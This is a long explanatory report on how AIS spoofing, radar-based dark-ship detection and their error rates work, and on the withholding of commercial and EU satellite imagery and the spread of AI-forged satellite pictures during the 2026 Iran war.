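### Why the tracks cannot name a culprit

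An AIS message contains no information about the satellite signal behind its position, such as the signal's strength or direction, so it can't be used to trace the transmitter. The place to which ships jump doesn't locate it either, since nobody supposes that the transmitter stood at the Jordanian airport. It can also be unclear which end of a jump is the true position, so SeaSpoofFinder has to try both. In the global study, the centre of a zone is the average of the points where jump lines cross, which for the zone "off Gaza" is on land, some 30 kilometres east of Tel Aviv.

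Attribution must therefore come from other sources. The Joint Maritime Information Center, run by a naval coalition, linked the central Red Sea interference to Sudan's civil war without naming a side, according to Baird Maritime's *Continued incidences of GPS interference, AIS spoofing reported in Middle East waters*. For Gaza, Raymaker and colleagues compared the daily number of spoofed ships with news timelines and found peaks during heavy airstrikes in December 2024 and assaults in early January 2025. Fighting was so frequent that some peaks would coincide with an event by chance, and the team reports no test for that. The team suspects the spoofing was spillover from air defence, but only radio measurements or accounts from operators could confirm this.

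The grades are similarly uncertain because they are judgements by people who could see which region each zone was in. Several of the paper's authors, one of them a maritime specialist, reviewed each zone separately and then settled on a label. They do not report how often they disagreed at first.

Knowledge of the region seems to have influenced the labels. The study grades a zone centred near Bangkok as corroborated, based on circular patterns and earlier spoofing around Shanghai, well over 2,000 kilometres away. Yet it classes the zone's own pattern as straight lines and its activity as a one-off. It grades another zone, centred beside Kaliningrad, as newly identified, with no outside evidence. Winkel and colleagues cite interference measurements that the monitoring company GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University made from a ship near Kaliningrad and published in 2025. The Bangkok grade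 looks too high and the Kaliningrad grade too low, so anyone who maps these labels should include the reasons for each one.

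## How do satellites find silent ships, and how often is the match wrong?

AIS data can show that a reported position is impossible, but not where the ship really is, and they contain nothing about ships that aren't broadcasting. Radar satellites can image those ships, but the images don't identify them, so software compares each ship in an image with AIS tracks from around the same time. If no track matches, the system labels the ship dark.

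"Dark" is thus an inference from a failed match. The ship may be silent, but a match can also fail because the software misplaced the ship or the track, no receiver picked up the broadcast, or the bright spot isn't a ship.

### From bright pixels to ships

Calm sea reflects most of a radar pulse away from the satellite, while a ship sends much of it back. Ships therefore appear as small clusters of bright pixels on a dark, grainy background. The background varies with wind and waves, so a fixed brightness limit would flag thousands of waves on a rough day. The standard detector, called constant false alarm rate (CFAR), compares each pixel with the sea around it instead. It flags a pixel if

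brightness > μ + n × σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in a ring of sea around the pixel, and n is a threshold that the analyst chooses. If the sea averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, and n is 14, a pixel must exceed 38.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* study mentioned earlier, applied this method to 753,030 Sentinel-1 images from 2016 to 2022. The team raised n in steps from 14 to 24 over those years because the image statistics drifted, and set each value so that the detector found 60 percent of broadcasting vessels 15 to 20 metres long. A neural network then discarded flagged spots that were likely noise and estimated the lengths of the remaining objects, with a typical error of about 22 metres.

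The detector found more than 95 percent of vessels over 50 metres and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate fell steeply below 25 metres, and rough seas made small boats even harder to find. The rate also fell when ships lay within a kilometre of each other, as they do in anchorages and queues. Bright neighbours in the ring raise μ and σ, which raises the limit. If they raised μ to 12 and σ to 5 in the example above, the limit would go from 38 to 82, and the detector would miss a ship with a brightness of 60.

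The team measured these rates on ships that were broadcasting AIS, because those were the only ships it knew were there. Silent boats may be harder to see, for example if more of them are made of wood or fibreglass.

### Where the radar puts a moving ship

A SAR satellite works out where an object lies along its flight path from the changing frequency of the echoes. The frequency rises as the satellite approaches the object and falls as it moves away, and the processor assumes that the satellite's own motion causes the whole change. A ship moving towards or away from the satellite adds a change of its own, which the processor misreads as a different position. The ship appears displaced along the flight path by

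shift = R × v ÷ V

where R is the distance from satellite to ship, v is the ship's speed along the line of sight, and V is the satellite's speed. For a distance of 850 kilometres, a line-of-sight speed of 7 metres a second and a satellite speed of 7.5 kilometres a second, the shift is

850,000 × 7 ÷ 7,500 ≈ 793 metres, or about 800 metres.

A ship moving toward the satellite appears too far forward along the flight path, and one moving away appears too far back. Because the satellite looks down at a slant, a ship sailing straight across the flight path must do roughly 22 knots to reach 7 metres a second along the line of sight. A tanker on the same heading at 12 knots would appear about 440 metres out of place. A ship sailing parallel to the flight path hardly shifts in the image, but it blurs.

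Cars and trucks shift too, and those travelling faster than 100 kilometres an hour on a coastal highway can appear over a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the water. The *Nature* study's filter for them removed about 1 percent of all detections.

Software can undo the shift if it knows the ship's speed and course. *FastSAR* (2026), which describes open-source software for forming radar images, demonstrates this for a ship moving at 3 metres a second along a channel. The speed and course usually come from AIS, so a false AIS track leads to a false correction as well as a false position, and a silent ship provides no AIS data for the correction.

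### Moving the AIS track to the moment of the image

AIS messages rarely arrive at the moment a satellite takes its image, so software must estimate where each broadcasting ship was at that time. The simplest way is to assume the ship kept its last reported course and speed. If a ship reported heading due north at 12 knots at 10:00 and the satellite took its image at 10:10, the ship should be two nautical miles farther north. The estimate gets worse as the time between message and image grows, especially for ships that turn often.

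*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates a ship's position with a probability map instead of a single point. The team built 1,296 maps from about 10 billion AIS positions, one for each combination of six vessel types, six speeds and 36 time intervals. One map, for example, records where tugs doing 10 knots were when they reported again ten minutes later. For each ship, the software combines the map for the last position before the image with the map for the first position after it. The value of the combined map at a radar contact is the score for matching the ship to that contact, in ships per square kilometre. The software accepts the highest-scoring pair, removes that ship and contact from the list, and repeats.

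Every contact has a best candidate, however poor, so the software also needs a rule for refusing a match. Kroodsma and colleagues derived one:

accept if p × r > d × r + f

Here p is the score, r is the chance that the radar detects the ship, d is the density of silent ships in the area, and f is the density of false contacts. The left side measures how likely the broadcasting ship is to have produced this contact, and the right side measures how likely something else is to have produced it. If false contacts are rare, the rule reduces to accepting the match when p is greater than d.

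In the team's study area in the Indian Ocean, there was about one unmatched contact per 37,000 square kilometres. If the AIS data narrow a ship's location to roughly 1,000 square kilometres, p is 0.001, which is 37 times the density of silent ships, and the match is safe. In a war zone with one silent ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the same match would be as likely to be wrong as right. The right threshold depends on the number of silent ships, which is usually what the analyst wants to find out.

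The *Nature* study avoided the problem by calculating that 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in its images, then choosing the threshold that produced that many matches. This makes the worldwide total about right, but individual matches can still be wrong, and a single global threshold will be too lenient where silent ships are unusually common.

Kroodsma and colleagues tested their method on 24 images from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2, taken over two tuna-fishing areas in 2019 and early 2020. Of the 493 contacts in the images, 391 matched a broadcasting vessel and 102 did not. Only about 2 percent of the likely matches were ambiguous, largely because ships are far apart in the open ocean.

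The radar also missed about a quarter of the vessels that were broadcasting, nearly all of them under 60 metres. It detected 60-metre vessels over 90 percent of the time and 20-metre vessels about 20 percent of the time. An AIS track with no radar contact is therefore weak evidence of a phantom ship if the vessel is small, but fairly good evidence if it is a large tanker. The team used the same detection rates to correct its count of silent vessels. If radar finds boats of a certain size 40 percent of the time, each unmatched contact of that size represents two or three boats. This correction raised the Indian Ocean count from 88 unmatched contacts to an estimated 172 silent vessels, give or take 30.

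Fishing crews in both areas also tied AIS beacons to their lines, and these beacons outnumbered the vessels several times over. The team had to remove the beacons from the data first, or the software would have reported hundreds of ships that the radar couldn't detect.

### Eight false dark ships for five true ones

Even a small rate of failed matches can produce more false dark ships than true ones, because most ships broadcast. Suppose an image covers 200 ships, of which five are truly silent, and the radar detects them all. If the match fails for 4 percent of the other 195, the system reports about eight false dark ships alongside the five true ones. Only 39 percent of its "dark" labels are then correct, although it handled 96 percent of the broadcasting ships properly. In general, with N ships, S of them silent, and a failure rate m,

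share of dark labels that are correct = S ÷ (S + m × (N − S))

The 4 percent is an assumption, and work on real harbours suggests it may be optimistic there. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues, 2026) paired Sentinel-1 images with AIS data from twelve busy American ports. For each ship, it took the AIS report closest in time to the image, up to 20 minutes away, and moved the reported position to the brightest spot within 500 metres. A ship doing 12 knots covers more than 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the rule works only for slow ships or reports sent very close to the time of the image. The team then inspected about 2,500 image crops that each showed a single vessel and kept 2,010. Some of the rejected crops had a position or ship size that disagreed with AIS, but others had missing data or badly drawn outlines,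 so the rejected fifth is not an error rate.

Area spoofing causes far more errors. A displaced ship still broadcasts, but its track appears in the wrong place. The radar contact at its true position has no matching track, so the system wrongly reports a dark ship. If the false position is inside the image, the system also wrongly reports a phantom there, because the track has no matching radar contact. If spoofing displaces 40 of the 195 broadcasting ships, the system reports 40 more false dark ships and up to 40 false phantoms.

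| Situation among 200 ships | Truly silent | False dark ships | Correct share of "dark" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match fails for 4% of broadcasting ships | 5 | 8 | 39% |
| Match fails for 1% | 5 | 2 | 72% |
| Match fails for 4%, more crews go silent | 40 | 6 | 86% |
| Match fails for 4%, spoofing displaces 40 ships | 5 | 46 | 10% |

When many crews switch AIS off, the label "dark" becomes more accurate. When positions are spoofed, the label is mostly wrong about ships that are broadcasting honestly. A false position can also hide a silent ship if it lands near one, because the software may match the two and report nothing unusual.

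The methods of the *Nature* study and of Kroodsma and colleagues treat AIS positions as true, which is reasonable for a fishing survey but unsafe near a spoofing transmitter. In the Black Sea, where Raymaker and colleagues found hundreds of ships with false positions, a simple comparison of radar and AIS would have labelled many ships as dark when they were broadcasting all along. It makes sense to check the AIS data for position jumps shared by several ships before counting any ship as dark. Similar numbers of unmatched radar contacts and unmatched AIS tracks are another warning sign. Software could try to pair them by ship length, but with a length error of about 22 metres it can't tell a 245-metre tanker from a 260-metre one.

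### How much traffic AIS misses

The *Nature* study is still the main global measurement of untracked shipping, though it covers only 2017 to 2021. Paolo and colleagues compared 23.1 million radar vessel detections with 53 billion AIS messages, in waters that make up over 15 percent of the ocean and hold more than three quarters of its industrial activity. They found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

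The team estimated false detections in remote waters where almost no ships broadcast. Even if every detection there were noise, only about 2 percent of all detections would be false. Some of the untracked activity also followed seasonal patterns that noise would not produce. West of the Korean Peninsula, the images showed the densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019, at about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Fishing there peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85 percent when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic.

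However, a ship that is "not publicly tracked" isn't necessarily silent. Most of the unmatched merchant ships were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many may have been broadcasting signals that weren't picked up. A second neural network inferred whether each vessel was a fishing vessel from its length and surroundings, with about 90 percent accuracy in tests. The study supports the conclusion that AIS alone gives a badly incomplete picture, but it doesn't show how many crews were hiding.

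### Coasts and small boats

The *Nature* study left out the first kilometre from shore, where rocks, piers and badly mapped coastlines produce false contacts. It removed objects that stayed in the same place across several images, which excluded oil platforms but also ships anchored for a long time. These choices make sense for a global survey, but they exclude some of the most important ships for someone watching a port or a narrow strait.

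The xView3 challenge, a public contest, measured how much harder ships are to find near the coast. The U.S. Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adopts commercial technology, and Global Fishing Watch ran it from August to November 2021. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which included 991 Sentinel-1 images of European and West African waters with 243,018 labelled objects. Contestants' programs had 15 minutes per image to find the objects, tell ships from fixed structures and fishing vessels from other ships, and estimate lengths.

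The contest scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects it finds). The winner scored 0.77 overall and 0.53 within two kilometres of shore. If precision and recall were both 0.53, a program would miss almost half the objects near shore, and almost half of its reports there would be false. Telling ships from fixed structures was easier, at 0.94. The overall score is lower than the *Nature* study's 95 percent for large ships, partly because most vessels in the xView3 data are under 40 metres and the contest included the coast.

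The scores are also uncertain because the labels may contain errors. Human labellers marked about 176,000 objects in 437 of the images, and software supplied other labels by matching contacts to AIS. Nobody checked the silent boats from a ship or a quay, so a program could lose points for finding a boat that the labellers had missed.

In November 2026, Vinge and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and the European Union Satellite Centre reported a test of whether a program can find ships in a compressed summary of a satellite image. The summary is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the original, which would speed up delivery. The program had a 95% chance of ranking a random image patch with a ship above a random patch without one (an AUC of 0.95). For vessels over 100 metres long, the estimated position was typically off by about 300 metres, enough to mistake one ship for its neighbour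 in an anchorage.

The test set had equal numbers of patches with and without ships. In open water nearly all patches are empty, so the same program would produce many more false alarms for each true find. Some patches labeled empty also contain silent ships, because the labels came from AIS. The program may therefore have partly learned to ignore the ships that a search for dark vessels is meant to find.

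### Does the silent ship have to broadcast?

A silent ship may not be breaking any rule, because the AIS requirement starts at 300 or 500 gross tonnage, depending on the voyage, and exempts fishing vessels. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, which a radar image doesn't show directly.

In *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate ships' gross tonnage from radar images. A neural network finds each ship in the image and estimates its length, width and type. A second program then looks up ships of similar size and type in a register and averages their tonnage. With length and width taken from the register, the average error was 21 percent. On a small set of real radar images with 10-metre resolution, the error was 14 percent when the team supplied the true dimensions and 58 percent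 when the network estimated them.

The error grows so much because tonnage depends on volume. The network's lengths and widths were off by about 18 percent on those images, and a hull that is 18 percent too large in all three dimensions has 64 percent too much volume. A 400-ton ship could be estimated at 170 tons, below both limits, or at 630, above both. The error matters most for small ships near the limits and hardly at all for a large tanker, because any plausible estimate for a tanker is far above 500 tons.

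The image network can classify ships only as general cargo ships, bulk carriers or fishing vessels, so it would misclassify any tanker. The image also can't show whether a ship is on an international or a domestic voyage, which determines the limit that applies. The estimate can help rank contacts for a closer look, but it can't establish that a ship broke the law.

### Listening for a ship's radio emissions

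Satellites can also find silent ships by their radio emissions. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) cites the French company Unseenlabs' own specifications, which list an accuracy of about one kilometre under the best conditions and a new look about every three hours. Software again has to match each detection to AIS, and one ship may carry several transmitters.

Grimm and colleagues had no access to real detections because the companies don't publish them. Instead, they simulated 17,081 detections by adding random errors to the AIS positions of cargo ships off the United States in January 2024. If the errors average one kilometre, as they assumed, about 4 percent of detections would land more than two kilometres from the ship.

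They then compared a complex statistical model with a simple rule that adds two penalties for each candidate track:

score = distance ÷ 6 km + time difference ÷ 3 hours

The rule picks the track with the lowest score. A track that passed one kilometre away two minutes earlier scores 0.18, and one that passed half a kilometre away 90 minutes earlier scores 0.58, so it chooses the first, which was farther away but much closer in time. When at least two tracks were possible, the simple rule chose correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the best version of the complex model and 41 percent for random choice.

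The team also removed the AIS tracks of a fifth of the ships to test whether the software could detect that they were silent. For 70 percent of the detections from those ships, no broadcasting ship was close enough to be a candidate. The other 30 percent had at least one wrong candidate nearby, so software that always accepts the best candidate would assign them to the wrong ships. The simple rule's scores separated these cases from true matches with an AUC of 0.90, which is useful but leaves some errors at any threshold.

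Real performance could be considerably worse than in the simulation, which had no missed or false signals and used only a sample of cargo ships as candidates, not all the traffic in the area. The simulation also cut every AIS track at gaps of more than about nine minutes, which mostly removed ships that go silent mid-voyage.

### Between one pass and the next

Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, so a pair covers most coastal waters about every six days. Overlapping tracks give Europe more frequent images. A ship that isn't broadcasting and is capable of 15 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square nautical miles an hour after the image, and after three hours the area is nine times as large.

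One response is to recognise the same ship in two images. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports a test of software that does this on board a satellite, comparing ships by type, size and position. The test in orbit covered three pairs of images with 242 vessel records, after a ground trial with 999. Precision and recall were above 0.80 for all but one pair of images. Results were weaker in crowded anchorages, where one ship may leave and a similar one take its place. For ships without AIS, matches were judged correct because the ships looked the same, so such a swap could have been counted as a correct match.

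*HARBOR* (Dantas, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2026) predicts a ship's movement from a single radar image. It treats the brighter end of the hull as the stern, because the wake also reflects radar, and assumes the ship is heading the other way. If the two ends differ in brightness by less than 10 percent, the program marks the heading as doubtful. It then draws a cone of likely future positions, using typical speeds and turns for small, medium and large ships. The team demonstrated it on a scene off southern Brazil.

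The typical speeds come from one day of traffic along the American coast, 1 January 2022. Ships in a war zone may wait, turn back or speed up, so the cone shows where an ordinary ship would go. It can help choose where to point the next satellite, but a ship found inside it isn't necessarily the one that went silent.

### Demonstrations and targets

Several systems intended to combine these sources have no published accuracy measurements. Sharma (2026), in *Dark VesselNet*, describes software that merges radar and optical images with AIS tracks and returns a probability that a ship is dark. The evidence is 15 software tests, which check, for example, that the distance formula works and that the program flags an impossible gap in a track. These tests show that parts of the code run correctly, but they don't measure how often the probability is right. Sharma acknowledges this and argues that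 nobody should call an unmatched radar contact a dark vessel without documenting how the matching was done.

A European Space Agency project on dark ships began in 2023 and was still under way in May 2026. According to the agency's *GSIN*, the system is meant to detect at least half of dark-ship activity in chosen regions and correctly predict a silent ship's track and location at least 80 percent of the time. Insurers, naval services and coast guards helped define what it should do. Users tried a live version, but these figures are targets, not measured results.

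An earlier ESA project with the data company Spire came closer to an ordinary commercial service. According to ESA's *SMS*, a customer could request one radar image a day of one location, such as a port, and receive a list of dark vessels. Spire demonstrated the service to customers in 2022. *SMS* gives no accuracy figures. It says that the product might need further work to fit into customers' operations, and that interest would also depend on which companies could supply the radar images.

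## What happens when satellite images are withheld or faked?

Checking an AIS track against a satellite image works only if somebody releases the image. During the 2026 war with Iran, the main American suppliers stopped releasing many of their images, while forged satellite pictures spread online.

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf states. In the first days, newsrooms used commercial images to report damage before governments described it. On 2 March, CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026).

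### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Many of these images came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose 200-odd satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. Customers normally received them within hours. On 6 March, Planet announced a 96-hour hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* describes a 9 March note to customers in which the company lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

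On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would comply with a US government request for all imagery suppliers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that the hold applied to images from 9 March onward. It therefore included some pictures that the 14-day rule would already have released. Planet expected to keep the hold until the conflict ended, but would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

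Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other large American supplier, has long refused to distribute images of US and allied bases. In wartime it may also limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where allied forces operate or adversaries attack. In March, Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* that the company denied any government had ordered these restrictions. In April, Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked all suppliers. The Pentagon would not comment.

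It is less clear when the hold ended. On 5 July the trade publication SatNews reported, without naming a source, that Planet had quietly reopened its Middle East archive. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported that the United States resumed its attacks on Iran two days later. In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarised a New York Times video describing restrictions over the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) again reported that Planet was limiting images at Washington's request. Yet the picture above Abdel-Ghani's article is a Planet image of a Saudi airport from 18 September. Access probably reopened in part and then narrowed again, though none of these reports dates a second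 hold.

### Delays that nobody announced

Free images from the European Union's Sentinel satellites filled part of the gap, until the EU began to delay those as well. The United States asked for the delay on 26 May. On 13 July, the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) imposed a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman. The decision's five coordinates enclose about 105,000 square kilometres of open sea, and the nearest corner is some 400 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz. Two weeks later the EU declared the decision null and void, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

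Other delays were unannounced. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, reported in October that images of those areas appeared a day late. Bellingcat, the investigative group where Williams works, traced the practice back to March and also found delays over the Israeli coast and eastern Mediterranean, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. On 5 November the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not name the places, and an EU spokesperson said such procedures are normally not public.

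A day-old image can't show where a moving ship is now, but it can still show whether yesterday's AIS track was accurate. Withholding images indefinitely prevents analysts from using them either to locate the ship or to check its track.

A supplier can also degrade an image before releasing it. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes an earlier episode in which users found abrupt gaps in Sentinel-2 coverage of the Red Sea. Imagery from one pass looked different on 28 April and on 30 April. Hunterbrook suspected that the aim was to give the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships there, only degraded and inaccurate ship positions. The Commission replied that the images were "still accessible". For matching software, a degraded image could be worse than a gap, since the program would treat a wrong position as correct.

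### The reasons and the objections

Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied personnel and civilians. The government could have ordered the hold under US law. Since 1992, US satellite operators have needed a federal licence that lets the government restrict images for national security, a power known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used it, according to CJR. A 2020 revision of the rules promised that any restriction would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. That promise probably didn't apply to the 2026 hold, because the hold was a request that Planet accepted.

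The companies also had commercial reasons to agree. Defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. According to a New York Times investigation relayed by Рудич (2026) in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, US defence and intelligence customers accounted for up to 59 percent of some operators' revenue.

Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted the targeting argument for a short delay but not for an indefinite one. Lair thought two weeks were enough and that the longer hold probably reflected embarrassment over what open sources had revealed. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite initiative Common Space, also suspected that the hold reflected a wish to control what Americans could see.

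Lair's point is strong for anything that moves. After 96 hours, a ship at 12 knots could be more than 1,100 nautical miles away. It is weaker for a damaged radar station, because an attacker deciding whether to strike again would want to know its condition weeks later. But Iran had other sources. It published satellite images of more than a hundred of its own strikes, and several outlets reported that it received imagery from China. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying imagery to Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US supplier. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that, according to the space-commerce official Kevin O'Connell, China can easily supply pictures of the same places. The indefinite hold therefore seems to have hindered journalists and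 researchers more than it hindered Iran.

The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick put the critical period for investigators at 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while accounts of it still conflict. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that the delay in getting satellite images mainly reduced how certain his team could be early on, so it had to qualify its findings more carefully. Iran's internet blackout also limited what civilians could send out, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, so investigators had fewer photographs from the ground as well as fewer satellite images to confirm them.

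### Who could still look

Planet's satellites kept taking pictures, but its software hid them from customers. The United States and Iran each had their own sources of images. Newsrooms that could afford them bought images from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Reuters used free Sentinel images in May to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's export terminal at Kharg Island, and Bloomberg used them to show tankers that were probably loading there.

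Some people could not afford satellite images. In September, displaced residents of southern Lebanon were paying 200 to 500 dollars for a single sharp image of their homes, according to Xinhua's *Satellite imagery offers an expensive window into war damage in S. Lebanon* (2026). Bellingcat lost a regular source for tracking ships that smuggle stolen grain and often hide or falsify their positions.

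### "No image" and "nothing there"

Many programs store only what they detect, so an image with no ships and a missing image both leave no record. A program that treats the two alike will report an empty sea wherever a supplier withholds images.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a large tanker lies off a port. Radar finds about 95 percent of ships that size, so an image with no ship in it lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If there is no image, the chance should stay at 50 percent, but a program that treats the missing image as empty water will also report 5 percent. The program would also report fewer dark ships on the day a hold on images began, even if no ship had moved.

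A gap can even be evidence that something is there, if suppliers withhold some pictures because of what they show. Let p be the chance that a ship is present before anyone checks for an image, a the chance that the supplier withholds the image if the ship is there, and b the chance that it does so if the ship is not. Then

chance of a ship, given no image = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When a supplier withholds all images of a region, it withholds those with a ship and those without at the same rate, so a missing image doesn't change the estimated chance that a ship is there. If the supplier instead withholds 80 percent of images with a ship and 20 percent of those without, a missing image raises a starting chance of 50 percent to 80 percent. In practice nobody outside the supplier knows these rates, and they are harder to guess when it releases images case by case.

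The released pictures had a similar bias. The images that Vantor gave the press early in the war mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, while Iran published images of damage to American ones. A model that learned from only one set would get a lopsided account of the war. The Washington Post eventually counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Ten of the structures were missing from Iran's pictures.

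Software can avoid the basic mistake by recording coverage separately from detections. For each place, it needs to record when the last usable image was taken and when it was released. If the gap between the two suddenly grows, that can reveal an unannounced delay. It is also worth keeping the original copy of each image because, as the Red Sea episode showed, the version on the public site may change.

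### The forged pictures

The best-known forgery of the war came from the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked English-language newspaper. It posted two pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a February 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain (*Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict*, 2026). The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of that image, in which buildings had changed shape. Agence France-Presse reported in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* that a row of cars stood in identical positions in the original and the fake.

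Iran did attack the Bahrain base, and genuine images from Planet and Airbus show damage there. The forgery showed invented damage at a base that had actually been damaged, and it named the wrong country. A system should discard the forged image but should not conclude from it that the base was unharmed.

Another picture supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish. Agence France-Presse also detected SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their images. A third picture, of burning oil fields in Qatar, still had the visible mark of Google's Gemini in one corner.

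Some forgers posed as investigators. An account on X used the logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, to post a faked picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery under attack. MizarVision posts only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that any account under its name on X was an impostor. The oil tanks in the picture were real, but someone had added smoke plumes, all at nearly the same stage of an explosion.

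Fakes were already spreading widely before the imagery restrictions began. On 4 March, two days before Planet first delayed its images, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said the war might already hold the record for viral AI fakes, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. DW's fact-checkers argue that fabricated pictures filled the gap left by the restrictions. The restrictions may also have made fakes harder to refute.

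| Check | What it exposed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with archive images | The Bahrain base labelled as Qatar | A fake with no public original, or one whose true location nobody has found |
| Printed coordinates | The painted aircraft | A fake without coordinates, or with real ones copied in |
| Visible AI watermark | The burning oil fields | A cropped picture |
| SynthID | The painted aircraft | Fakes made with other companies' tools or by hand |
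| Smoke and building shapes | Ras Laffan and the Bahrain base | A more careful fake |
| History of the account | The false MizarVision | A genuine account that posts a fake, as the *Tehran Times* did |

A failed check is good evidence of forgery, but most of these checks caught careless mistakes, so an image that passes them all may still be false.

### Real pictures dismissed as fake

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Satellite images showed that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos helped investigators identify a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. President Trump denied US involvement. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

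Genuine photographs of the victims and their graves circulated alongside AI-made ones. As a result, Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified pictures as AI-made or recycled, for reasons such as lighting that looked too good, according to Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Researchers call this the liar's dividend, meaning that people can dismiss real evidence because convincing fakes exist.

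Grok, the AI tool built into X, made the same error. It identified a real photograph of the destruction in Minab as an old picture and repeated the mistake for hours. People who disputed the photograph then cited Grok's answer. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said that fakes had slowed the group's investigators down but had not changed how they reach conclusions.

### How far the defences go

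Automatic detectors could add to this error. DW's fact-checkers ran the picture of the burning oil fields through a detector called ImageWhisperer, which rated it as probably AI-made with 73 percent confidence. They warned that such tools are known to give false positives. One score on a picture with a visible Gemini watermark is very little evidence of how well detectors work on satellite images. A 73 percent score also doesn't necessarily mean that 73 percent of pictures with that score are fake.

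As with "dark" labels on ships, even a detector with a low error rate produces many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. If 50 of 1,000 incoming pictures are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones will flag 45 fakes and about 48 genuine pictures. A single score for a whole image also can't show which part of a composite someone added. Most of the Ras Laffan picture, for example, was a real photograph.

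Provenance marks take the opposite approach by certifying what is real. C2PA, the main standard, attaches a record of an image's origin and edits to the file. Alimardani judged that it was not yet a factor in the Iran war, because most phones don't sign pictures, most AI models don't add the record and most platforms don't display it. Satellite companies are few, so they could adopt it more easily than phone makers. A signed record with coordinates would have exposed the Bahrain picture at once. But it would not show whether a company had degraded an image before signing it or withheld others.

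An independent satellite can settle a dispute by photographing the place again. When pictures circulated of the main civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire during a militant attack, Vantor's satellite images helped confirm that they were fake. This requires clear weather or a radar satellite, a pass soon after the event and a supplier willing to publish the images. During the hold, Planet and Vantor restricted images of the places where people most needed a second look. The Sentinel satellites still covered those places, but at a resolution too coarse to show most damage to a single radar.

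Planet's older pictures were still available, so new images could be compared with them. An old image can confirm the buildings and roads in a new one but not the new damage, and a fake made from a real photograph will also match the buildings. Things that move, such as cars, are more revealing. They should be in different places in a genuine later picture, but in the Bahrain fake the cars had not moved.

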